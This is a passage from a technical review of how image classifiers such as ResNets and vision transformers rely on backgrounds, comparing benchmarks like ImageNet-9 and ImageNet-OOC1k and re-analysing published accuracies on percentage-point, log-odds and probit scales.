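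Results for individual classes suggest another source of loss that higher accuracy won't remove. Piekarek and Szyc found that accuracy fell most for objects such as maypoles, seat belts, neck braces and rugby balls. Averaged over the networks, accuracy on maypoles falls from 98.4% in the unaltered photographs to 10.2% on real backgrounds. ResNet-152, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-L all lose 86.7 points on this class, despite their different designs. Piekarek and Szyc conclude that these losses come more from the training data than from the architecture. The human ratings suggest that the cut-outs also contribute, since maypoles are rated only "questionable" and people may not recognise one without its dancers either.

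But the ratings don't explain everything. Accuracy also falls on some "very good" classes. On real backgrounds, it drops from 83.3% to 31.5% for buckles and from 100% to 57.2% for whistles. Other classes gain when their background changes. Accuracy rises from 54.2% to 74.3% for typewriter keyboards and from 70.8% to 83.4% for pomegranates. Such gains offset some of the losses in the average, so a network could have an average fall of zero and still depend on backgrounds for many classes.

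### ImageNet-OOC1k

A network that had stopped using backgrounds would classify a pasted object equally well whether or not the background suited it. Domenic Bersch, Hai Van Tran and Gemma Roig tested this in *How Far Is Too Far?* by pasting objects onto backgrounds with many degrees of mismatch, rather than only onto matching or random ones. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds made from ImageNet validation photographs. A person supervised the software that removed each original object and filled the hole, and kept only the results that looked right.

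The distance between object and background comes from classifiers themselves. In its last layer, an ImageNet classifier has a list of weights for each of the 1,000 classes, and it scores a class by how well the image's features match that list. Two classes with similar lists respond to similar features. For classes i and j with weight lists uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

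which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The team calculated these distances for ten classifiers, five of them convolutional networks and five vision transformers. They put the ten sets of distances on a common scale, averaged them, and stretched the result to run from 0 to 1. Hens come out close to other birds, and holsters close to weapons.

Each background is labeled with the class of the object originally in it. The team ranked all other classes by their distance from that class and pasted in objects from across the ranking. They used 260 of the backgrounds and 918 object classes to make 953,862 composites. They then tested 35 models on these images, including ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, many vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from captions.

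All 35 models are less accurate when the mismatch is greater. Their accuracy falls by 9 to 19 points, and by 14.5 on average, from the 25 nearest ranks to the 25 farthest. The images at both ends of the ranking are pasted, so pasting can't easily explain the difference. After the team adjusted for the size and placement of the objects and for how hard each cut-out and background was in general, a fall of 9.9 points remained.

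Measuring classifiers with a distance taken from classifiers risks circularity. To check for this, the team took three networks that had learned from images without labels and added to each a last layer trained on ImageNet's classes. Distances from those layers produced an average fall of 12.0 points, so the result doesn't depend on the original ten classifiers. The kind of distance does matter, because when the team ranked classes by WordNet or by the similarity of their photographs, accuracy fell and then rose again towards the most distant classes. The steady decline therefore holds for mismatch as a classifier's last layer represents it, which may not be what a person would call an unlikely place for an object.

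The correlation between distance and accuracy also varied a great deal between individual backgrounds. It was zero or negative for 184 of the 260, as in the overall result, and positive for the other 76. Most nature scenes were among the 184, while rooms, roads and other human surroundings were more common among the 76. The team suggests that a nature scene may create stronger expectations about what belongs in it, but hasn't tested this.

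The team did not compare the fall with model accuracy, so it remains unclear whether more accurate models have a smaller fall. The fall averages 13.3 points for model families that were not used to define the distance and 17.2 points for additional ResNets and EfficientNets. These averages don't answer the question, because the first group mixes models of different accuracy, from Inception-v3 to ConvNeXt-XL.

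One of the checks for circularity gives the falls of eight models when the distance comes from other models' last layers. The fall is 14.0 points for ViT-B/32, 8.8 for ViT-B/16 and 9.4 for ViT-L/16. Paul and Chen list ImageNet accuracies of 81.3%, 84.0% and 85.2% for transformers of these three designs, though possibly from different training runs. If those accuracies apply here, the fall shrinks at first as accuracy rises, then stops shrinking. But ResNet-50 has a smaller fall than EfficientNet-B3, 10.5 points against 11.9, although EfficientNets tend to be more accurate. Eight models selected for another purpose aren't enough to settle whether a gap remains at every accuracy.

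The benchmark also tests objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, which carry no information. Models score about 12 to 16 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. Some of the drop probably comes from cutting out the object. Some also comes from losing helpful context, which would lower the accuracy of any model that had learned to use surroundings as evidence, even if backgrounds never misled it.

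The opposite test, in which models see a background without any object, shows how much information backgrounds carry about an object's class. Six representative models named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, almost nine times the share expected by chance. BEiT and ConvNeXt models, among the strongest of the 35, had the highest accuracies on these images. Strong networks evidently still extract information from backgrounds, though this test doesn't show how they use it when an object is present.

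Part of the remaining loss seems to arise after a network has already detected the object. A suitable method can show which class each of a vision transformer's patches supports. The team found that in some of ViT-B/16's errors, many patches supported the right class. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the model's top five. A simple rule that sometimes replaced the model's first answer with its second, based on where the supporting patches lay, corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule, so the gain on new images may be smaller. Some of the loss is therefore avoidable in principle, though ordinary training has not removed it. But in most of the extra errors at large distances, no patch showed much sign of the object.

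### Backgrounds chosen against the network

An average over many backgrounds doesn't show the effect of the worst one. To find it, Xiao and colleagues combined each object with many backgrounds from other classes. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

They tested a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L by placing objects that were not insects on backgrounds from insect photographs. The most effective background made the network classify 52% of the objects as insects, but most backgrounds did so far less often. For 66.6% of the objects, at least one background caused this error, so the most effective one alone accounts for most of the vulnerable objects.

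Average accuracy can improve a good deal while the worst-case figure hardly moves. Suppose each of 1,000 backgrounds independently misleads a network on 1% of objects. A random background then lowers accuracy by one point, but the chance that no background misleads the network on a given object is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If a better network halves the risk to 0.5%, the average loss also halves, but 99.3% of objects still have at least one background that misleads it. Real backgrounds are not independent, since a few mislead networks on many objects and some objects are recognized on almost any background. But the worst case still depends on the rarest failures and on the number of backgrounds tried, and trying more can only make it look worse.

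This also limits what we can conclude from the 87.5% about ordinary use. It measures what happens when someone can choose a background for each object while seeing the network's answers. When other classifiers made the choice and had to use one background type for each kind of object, Li found a loss of only 6.6 points on new photographs. Malik (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, describes a method that gives an attacker more freedom. It uses an image-generating model to create new backgrounds around an object and can adjust them specifically to cause errors, so the attacker doesn't need to find a suitable photograph.

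The worst-case comparison across classifiers is very small. Paul and Chen report scores for the same three networks as before on the Backgrounds Challenge, a public test that Xiao and colleagues released with ImageNet-9. A higher score means that fewer objects are vulnerable to an adversarial background. ResNet-50 scores 22.3%, ViT L-16 scores 20.0% and BiT scores 3.8%. The two networks with far higher ImageNet accuracy do no better than ResNet-50, and BiT, which has the smallest BG-Gap, does worst by a wide margin. BiT's score is hard to trust because its accuracy on Original is unexpectedly low. ViT L-16 doesn't have this problem, and its score suggests that several points of extra ImageNet accuracy, together with a much larger training set, can leave worst-case performance about the same.

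## The case that the gap only follows overall accuracy

The BG-Gap cannot be larger than the share of Mixed-Rand images a network gets wrong. A network with 95% accuracy on Mixed-Rand has a gap of at most 5 points, even if misleading backgrounds cause all its errors. The gap has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, so a falling gap may mean only that better classifiers make fewer errors of every kind.

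### How a constant effect produces a shrinking gap

Suppose a network scores each object by the evidence for the right class minus the evidence against it, and answers correctly when the score is positive. Suppose also that a background of the right class adds the same amount, b, to every score. The background then changes the answer only for objects whose score would otherwise lie between −b and zero. A strong network has fewer such objects than a weak one, because most of its scores are far above zero. Its BG-Gap is therefore smaller, even though the background contributes as much evidence as it does in the weak network.

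How fast the gap shrinks depends on how the balances are distributed. If they follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, adding b raises the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount. The log-odds gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand would then be the same for every network. If that gap were 1, a network with 80% accuracy on Mixed-Same would have a BG-Gap of 20.5 points. The BG-Gap would fall to 13.2 points at 90% accuracy, 7.5 at 95%, and 1.7 at 99%.

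### Three measures on the 2020 results

The accuracies that Xiao and colleagues published can be used to check whether something like this happened. The table below includes the five networks they trained on IN-9L, which are comparable because they learned from the same images with the same training settings. They are ordered by accuracy on Original, from AlexNet (86.7%) to VGG16-BN, a 16-layer VGG (97.6%). The error ratio is the number of errors on Mixed-Rand divided by the number on Mixed-Same. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in the paper.

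| Network | Trained on | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | BG-Gap (points) | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 2.42 | 1.06 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | IN-9L | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 2.44 | 1.05 |
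| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 1.59 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 1.53 | 0.52 |

For AlexNet, the calculation is

ln(0.762/0.238) − ln(0.542/0.458) = 1.164 − 0.168 = 0.996,

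which rounds to 1.00. For VGG16-BN, it is 2.314 − 1.266 = 1.048. The BG-Gap falls by 9 points between these two networks, while the log-odds gap stays where it was.

The error ratio even rises from AlexNet to VGG16-BN. When the background stops matching, AlexNet's errors increase by a factor of 1.9 and VGG16-BN's by a factor of 2.4. The ratio of correct answers falls, since AlexNet gets 1.41 times as many right on Mixed-Same as on Mixed-Rand and VGG16-BN only 1.17 times as many. The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the product of these two ratios, and for the IN-9L networks the rise in the error ratio almost exactly cancels the fall in the ratio of correct answers.

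Sampling error doesn't change this picture. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of a log-odds gap is

√[1/(n p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n p₂(1 − p₂))],

with n = 4,050 images. For the IN-9L networks this comes to between 0.05 and 0.07, so their log-odds gaps are indistinguishable. Nor does guessing explain the result. Rescaling all the accuracies so that random guessing counts as zero gives log-odds gaps between 1.02 and 1.09, still with no trend.

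The networks pretrained on all of ImageNet are less regular. MobileNet-v3 and DPN-92, the weakest and strongest of them, differ clearly in BG-Gap, but their log-odds gaps differ by only 0.06, which is less than one standard error. Their comparison is therefore not solid evidence of progress on the log-odds scale. ResNet-50's log-odds gap of 0.37 is about three standard errors below MobileNet-v3's, so ResNet-50 does seem to depend less on backgrounds, although two of the other networks are more accurate than it is. Across all five networks, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy is −0.5 for the log-odds gap and +0.2 for the error ratio, compared with −0.7 for the BG-Gap. With so few networks, none of these correlations establishes a trend.

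Paul and Chen tested the vision transformer ViT L-16 on the same images, which extends the comparison to an ImageNet accuracy of 85.2%. Its log-odds gap is 0.54, close to DPN-92's and to the 0.51 calculated from the scores they quote for ResNet-50. BiT's gap is only 0.28, but its low accuracy on ordinary photographs makes it a doubtful case.

More training data can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9's own, smaller training set gets 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Its BG-Gap of 20.2 points is well above that of the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, but its log-odds gap is smaller, at 0.89 compared with 1.06. The difference in log-odds gaps is about two standard errors, so it may be partly chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the extra photographs made the network less dependent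 on backgrounds.

The same correction applies to the pasting loss. In percentage points, DPN-92 loses much less than MobileNet-v3, but in log-odds it loses slightly more (1.64 versus 1.48). On this scale, DPN-92 handles cut-and-paste images no better than we would expect from its higher accuracy on Original.

### Accuracy on the line

Studies of other test sets have found a similar regularity across many more classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on new images from the same source as their training images and on images from a different source. For many pairs of test sets, the models fell almost exactly on a line when one accuracy was plotted against the other on a probit scale.

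The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 97.7% to 2, so it stretches differences near 100% much as log-odds do. The relation is

accuracy on the second test ≈ Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + offset).

The line accounts for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, changing the training time or training-set size moved models along the line but not off it.

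A line like this provides a baseline for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the need for one with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% to 75% on the harder test and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher accuracy on both tests, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

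ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ its accuracy on the harder one, and β(acc₁) the accuracy that the baseline predicts. They fitted β as a straight line in log-odds, using only models trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any special method for robustness. There were 78 of these, from AlexNet to EfficientNet.

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on a new test set is above or below what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. On ImageNetV2, it is −0.28 points for AlexNet, −0.77 for ResNet-50 and 0.32 for a version of EfficientNet-b7, although the ImageNet accuracies of AlexNet and EfficientNet-b7 are almost 28 points apart. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 therefore rose about as much as the networks' gains on ImageNet predict. Some models with far more training data did slightly better, by up to about 2 points, but a ResNet-101 trained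 on 300 million images did not.

ImageNetV2 doesn't swap backgrounds, so its line doesn't measure how much classifiers depend on them. But the same method can be applied to ImageNet-9, with Mixed-Same as the ordinary test and Mixed-Rand as the harder one. A constant log-odds gap is then a line with a slope of 1, shifted down by the size of the gap. If better classifiers stayed on this line, their BG-Gaps would still fall, but their effective robustness would be zero.

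This is close to what the IN-9L networks show. Subtracting AlexNet's log-odds gap from the Mixed-Same log-odds of the other four networks predicts Mixed-Rand accuracies of 70.7% for ShuffleNet, 76.7% for ResNet-50, 78.1% for Wide-ResNet-50x2 and 78.9% for VGG16-BN. The measured accuracies are 69.4%, 75.6%, 78.0% and 78.0%. All four are below the predictions, so none of these later designs has a smaller log-odds gap than AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

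The corresponding prediction for the pretrained networks, starting from MobileNet-v3, is less accurate. EfficientNet-b0 scores 0.8 points below the prediction, while DPN-92 scores 1.1 points above it, Wide-ResNet-50x2 1.7 points above and ResNet-50 4.2 points above. Only the ResNet-50 difference is clearly larger than sampling error. A line fitted to all five networks has a slope of 1.13 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with either a constant gap or a slowly shrinking one.

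### Why a line might appear, and when it doesn't

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which such lines arise. There are two classes, each a round cloud of points with a normal distribution, and a linear classifier separates them. On the second test, the distance between the class centres changes by a factor α and the spread of each cloud by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so this movement hardly matters. What remains is

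Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

for every classifier that did not learn anything about the random direction. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Swapping backgrounds doesn't satisfy this condition. Backgrounds predict the label in training, so the classifier has learned to use the same direction in which the test images change. The drop in accuracy also takes a different form. In the model, accuracy falls because the slope is below 1, and the line has no offset. For the IN-9L networks, the slope in log-odds is 0.97 and nearly all the drop comes from an offset of about 1, as expected if a suitable background contributed a fixed amount of evidence. So the theory doesn't explain why the ImageNet-9 results are so regular, and five networks are weak evidence that the line continues.

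In practice, too, accuracy on an ordinary test does not always determine accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between the two for tissue images from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. For photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, where background, lighting and angle all change, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs.

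Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data together with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that accuracy on the second test falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They also proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under such conditions. If backgrounds worked this way, the most accurate networks would do worst on Mixed-Rand. The 2020 results show no such reversal, but because one was possible, rising accuracy on a background test is an empirical finding.

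Benchmarks may give a clean line because of their design. Li cites Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears when a benchmark preserves the association between misleading features and labels. If fish are in water in both tests, a network that relies on water gains accuracy on both, and the two accuracies rise together. The line is then weak evidence about what would happen if the association were reversed, which by this argument should break the line.

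ImageNet-9 allows a partial test, because Mixed-Next always supplies a background from the wrong class. In the plot by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy on Mixed-Next still rises with ImageNet accuracy. So reversing the association between background and class didn't reverse the overall ranking of these networks, though a line fitted to a few points can rise even when the points are widely scattered.

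### Li's test away from the ceiling

Li's 40-classifier test is a better check of both arguments because it includes deliberately misleading combinations of objects and backgrounds. Li compared each classifier's ImageNet accuracy with its accuracy on the pasted images, both on the probit scale. For the 14 held-out classifiers on the second set of photographs, the correlation is 0.873 over all combinations and 0.928 on the hardest pairing. Li had decided in advance that a fall of more than 0.2 would mean the linear relationship had weakened, but the correlation rose slightly, although the uncertainty interval for the change includes zero.

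The hardest pairing also left the ranking of the classifiers mostly intact. Li called one classifier's lead over another reliable if the lower bound of that lead, measured over all combinations, was above zero. This gave 127 pairs of classifiers on the first set of photographs and 79 on the second. None of them met the criterion for a reversal, which was that the upper bound of the lead on the hardest pairing be below −2 points. Ten pairs changed order in the raw scores. The clearest case on the first set was VGG-16, which led the transformer XCiT-S24 by 2.5 points over all combinations and trailed it by 4.5 on the hardest pairing. With 206 pairs to examine, a few changes of this size could be due to chance.

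These results don't fully answer Salaudeen and colleagues, because the hardest pairing only partly reverses familiar associations. It puts trucks on the sea, which appears in 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but also puts trains among trees, which appear in 60% of the train photographs.

A high correlation also doesn't show that backgrounds affect all classifiers equally, because correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If the slope is 1 in log-odds, every classifier loses the same amount. If the slope is above 1, weaker classifiers lose more, and the gap narrows as accuracy rises even if every point lies on the line.

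In Li's data the slope appears to be above 1. Plotting the 14 classifiers' log-odds on the hardest pairing against their log-odds over all combinations gives a slope of 1.26, with a standard error of 0.09. The correlation is 0.97. The drops in log-odds, again new arithmetic on published accuracies, show the same thing for individual classifiers. On the second set of photographs, MobileNetV3-Small falls from 31.2% over all combinations to 23.2% on the hardest pairing, and EVA Giant falls from 53.8% to 49.4%. These falls are

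ln(0.312/0.688) − ln(0.232/0.768) = 0.41

for MobileNetV3-Small and 0.18 for EVA Giant. On the first set they are 0.47 and 0.06.

The other classifiers fit the pattern. On the second set, the mean log-odds drop is 0.37 for the six classifiers with an ImageNet accuracy below 80% and 0.17 for the eight above it. The drop's rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy is about −0.86. This seriously weakens the claim that the gap shrinks only because of a ceiling. Accuracies in this test average about 50%, where log-odds and percentage points rise almost in proportion, so converting to log-odds leaves the trend as strong as it was, except perhaps within single kinds of object.

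The total fall in accuracy on real backgrounds follows a similar pattern in ImageNet-BG, a benchmark of 13 networks from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-L. On its best cut-outs, accuracy falls by 0.91 in log-odds for AlexNet, 0.58 for both VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and 0.38 for ConvNeXt-L. However, these falls include the loss from pasting itself, and the extra loss from using a real background instead of a blank or noisy one is no smaller for ConvNeXt-L than for ResNet-152.

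Someone who accepts Li's trend can still argue that accuracy predicts the drop well. This weaker form of the accuracy explanation allows backgrounds to matter less as accuracy rises, but it means that no class of modern classifiers has yet shown much more robustness than its accuracy would suggest. The stronger form, that backgrounds matter as much as ever and the gap shrinks only because of arithmetic, fits the IN-9L networks very well but Li's classifiers badly.

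### What each scale answers

Whether to use percentage points, error ratios or log-odds depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more photographs out of 100 a classifier will get wrong when the background no longer suits the object. By that measure VGG16-BN is clearly better than AlexNet, with 13 additional errors against 22, and it makes fewer additional errors whether or not the ceiling on accuracy explains the difference.

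The error ratio has a different practical use, which is to show the factor by which errors will increase. If a company has accepted an error rate after testing on ordinary backgrounds, a factor of 2.4 is a more serious surprise than a factor of 1.9, even though the network with the larger factor makes fewer errors in total.

Log-odds can help test whether the background's contribution to the decision has changed, but the result depends on how the evidence is assumed to be distributed. The probit scale, which assumes a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, gives gaps of 0.61, 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.57 for the five IN-9L networks, a slight decline that doesn't appear in log-odds. The decline is within sampling error, but with many more images the two scales could give different answers about whether the gap was constant.

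Both scales can also mislead when a network makes errors that don't depend on the image. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that sometimes picks a class at random instead of using the image. If DPN-92 did this for half of all images, its BG-Gap would fall from 7.8 points to 3.9 and its log-odds gap from 0.52 to 0.16, even though the background would affect its answers on the other half as much as before. A weak network may therefore have a small gap because many of its answers are close to random.

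Comparing networks with nearly the same accuracy avoids most of these difficulties. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9's ordinary images gets 73.8% on Mixed-Same, and one trained on Mixed-Rand images gets 71.3%. On Mixed-Rand, the first gets 53.6% and the second gets 71.5%, so the first depends more on backgrounds by any reasonable scale.

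## What classifiers read from the background alone

Covering the object in a photograph leaves a classifier with only the background. Stronger networks name the hidden object more often than weaker ones do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ImageNet accuracy had risen because networks learned to ignore backgrounds. Stronger networks also lose less accuracy when the background changes, and any explanation of this smaller loss has to account for their better performance on backgrounds alone.

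### AlexNet and people

A network trained only on ImageNet's backgrounds shows most clearly how much information they contain. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained one copy of AlexNet on whole photographs, one on objects cropped to their bounding boxes, and one on backgrounds with every bounding box filled in black. They tested each copy on 50,000 images of each kind.

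| Trained on | Training images | Whole photographs (%) | Objects (%) | Backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 1,281,167 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 3.8 |
| Objects | 544,539 | 33.4 | 60.8 | 1.4 |
| Backgrounds | 289,031 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

The network trained on backgrounds picks the exact class out of 1,000 for 14.4% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. It had the fewest training images, and some of its test images were almost entirely black because the box filled the frame, so the backgrounds probably contain more information than it used. The ordinary network gets only 3.8% on the same pictures, but that may understate what it has learned about backgrounds, since all three networks do badly on images unlike their training images.

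Zhu and colleagues also compared AlexNet with people. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they merged the classes into 127 broader ones. They gave volunteers 256 images, at about two minutes per image. People did better than AlexNet on objects, by 81.3% to 75.3%, but AlexNet did better on backgrounds, by 41.7% to 18.4%. The standard error for the people is about 2.4 points, so AlexNet's lead on backgrounds is too large to be due to chance. But AlexNet had trained on labelled backgrounds and the volunteers, as far as the paper reports, had not. The result therefore shows that backgrounds contain more evidence than people normally notice, but not that an ordinary classifier finds more in a background than a person does.

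Much of the evidence in the background is redundant once the object is visible. When Zhu and colleagues added the outputs of the background network to those of the object network, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.8%. A network can therefore learn a lot about backgrounds but gain little accuracy from it on ordinary photographs.

### The 2020 series on ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues tested their pretrained networks on Only-BG-T images, in which tiled background covers the object. From lowest to highest ImageNet accuracy, MobileNet-v3 scored 15.7%, EfficientNet-b0 11.9%, ResNet-50 17.8%, Wide-ResNet-50x2 20.7% and DPN-92 20.6%. Random guessing would score 11.1%. DPN-92's score is more than five standard errors above MobileNet-v3's. The rank correlation between these scores and ImageNet accuracy is 0.8. If the five networks were ordered at random, the correlation would be at least that high about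 one time in 15.

EfficientNet-b0 is an exception. Its background-only accuracy is barely above chance, yet its BG-Gap of 11.9 points is the second largest of the five. The two metrics evidently measure different things.

Background-only accuracy rises more regularly among the five networks trained from scratch on IN-9L, from 41.5% for AlexNet to 45.7% for VGG16-BN, while their BG-Gap shrinks. All five were trained on the same photographs, so extra training data can't be the cause.

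These scores are far higher than those of the pretrained networks, no doubt partly because the pretrained networks choose from 1,000 classes and can give answers outside the nine, such as "seashore". If only the top-ranked class counts, random guessing among all 1,000 would score about 4%, so 11.1% may be too high a baseline for the pretrained networks.

Some of the score may also come from the object, because the filled-in rectangle shows how large the object was, and size is a clue to class. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on background-only images, higher than any of the pretrained networks.

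Xiao and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. The first is that classifiers may need evidence from backgrounds to reach their present accuracy, in which case progress on ImageNet requires using backgrounds better. The second is that the architecture and training method may favour background features the network does not need, in which case a training method that penalised their use might remove them with little loss of accuracy.

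The results give some support to the idea that networks could do without image backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds are uninformative, gets 73.2% on Original, against 86.0% for one trained on ordinary photographs. Most of this 13-point gap seems to come from learning on pasted images, because a ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds do suit the class, gets only 75.0%. Only about 2 points seem to come from losing the background's information. However, these were weak networks with only nine classes to tell apart, and backgrounds may matter more for the difficult photographs on which today's best classifiers differ.

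### Thirty-two networks with the object whited out

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) ran the largest comparison from that period in *Time for a Background Check!*, testing 32 ready-made networks on 31,801 ImageNet validation photographs. They started with all 50,000 and dropped those in which the object filled less than 5% of the picture, because most networks still classified them correctly with the object masked. They also dropped those in which it filled more than 70%, because too little background remained. In one experiment they covered the object with a white patch, and in the other they kept the object and replaced its background with white or a texture.

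The paper gives exact figures for seven of the networks. Their accuracies on unaltered photographs were measured on the selected 31,801, so they are higher than the usual ImageNet accuracies.

| Network | Unaltered (%) | Object whited out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 0.89 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7 | 2.28 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6 | 3.78 |
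| ResNeXt-50 32x4d (semi-weakly supervised) | 84.6 | 3.75 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 87.4 | 5.88 |

With the object whited out, accuracy rises more than sixfold from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101. The standard errors are around a tenth of a percentage point or less because there are so many images. The team also found photographs that every network above a certain strength, and none below it, classified correctly from the background alone. These selected examples show that stronger networks pick up additional associations, but not how common this is.

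When the background changed instead, all 32 networks lost accuracy, but the more accurate ones lost less. Textured backgrounds generally reduced accuracy more than white ones. On VOC12, a smaller collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textured ones. As on ImageNet-BG, these losses include any caused by cutting out the object.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute both trends to the networks' growing "expressive power", their capacity to learn complicated patterns. They didn't measure this capacity separately from accuracy, and the strongest networks, the two ResNeXts in the table, also learned from far larger collections than ImageNet, of up to about a billion images. But the rise is already clear in the five networks listed above them, from 0.89% to 3.78%, and the smaller ResNeXt does no better than EfficientNet-b1 despite its additional data.

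*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) provides a check using five networks from a public library that were trained only on ImageNet. It reports their accuracy on whole photographs, on objects with the background masked, and on backgrounds with the object masked. The column for the fall in accuracy is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Network | Whole photographs (%) | Objects only (%) | Fall without background (points) | Backgrounds only (%) |
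|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 42.4 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 67.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 |

Both trends also appear here. AlexNet has the lowest accuracy on backgrounds alone and loses the most accuracy when they are removed. Its background-only accuracy of 3.7% is close to the 3.8% that Zhu and colleagues measured for their AlexNet. ResNet-18 scores much higher than in the test by Sehwag and colleagues, probably in large part because *ImageNet-Hard* kept the photographs with tiny objects. Only the direction of the trend is therefore comparable between the two tests. After VGG-16, the loss from removing backgrounds stops shrinking, while background-only accuracy continues to rise.

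### Whether part of the object is still visible

If the annotators boxed only one of several ants in a photograph, a network that still predicts "ant" once the box is covered is doing so from the remaining ants rather than the background. Sehwag and colleagues assumed that such faulty boxes affect all networks, so they compared each network with ResNet-18 instead of relying on its score alone.

That comparison removes the problem only if faulty boxes help all networks equally, which is doubtful because a stronger network is presumably better at recognising a small or half-hidden ant. Leftover objects could then produce the trend in the table even if no network had learned more about backgrounds.

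The boxes seem good on the whole. *Corner Cases* (2025) compares ImageNet's validation boxes with those from Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects. The average overlap is 0.87, where 1 means identical rectangles, though it is below 0.8 for 139 classes. *Corner Cases* concludes that the amount of leftover object is negligible. That may be true for most purposes, but the rise from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101 is only 5 points. Leftovers in one photograph out of 20 would be enough to produce it if ResNeXt-101 recognised them and ResNet-18 did not.

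Better evidence comes from backgrounds that people have inspected. Background-only accuracy still rose on Only-BG-T, which Xiao and colleagues had checked by hand. On the inspected backgrounds in *How Far Is Too Far?*, BEiT and ConvNeXt models also scored higher than older convolutional networks. Leftover objects may therefore exaggerate the trend that Sehwag and colleagues found, but they are unlikely to be its only cause.

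### How both trends can hold

A network can become better at reading backgrounds and still lose less when they mislead it, provided that it improves even more at reading objects. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose a network has to choose between two classes, and that evidence from the object, f, and evidence from the background, b, add up in log-odds. The log-odds of a correct answer are then

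f + b on a helpful background, and f − b on a misleading one.

With the object covered, f is zero and only b remains.

| Network | f | b | Helpful background (%) | Misleading background (%) | Gap (points) | Background alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1 | 0.5 | 82 | 62 | 19.5 | 62 |
| Stronger | 3 | 0.8 | 98 | 90 | 7.8 | 69 |

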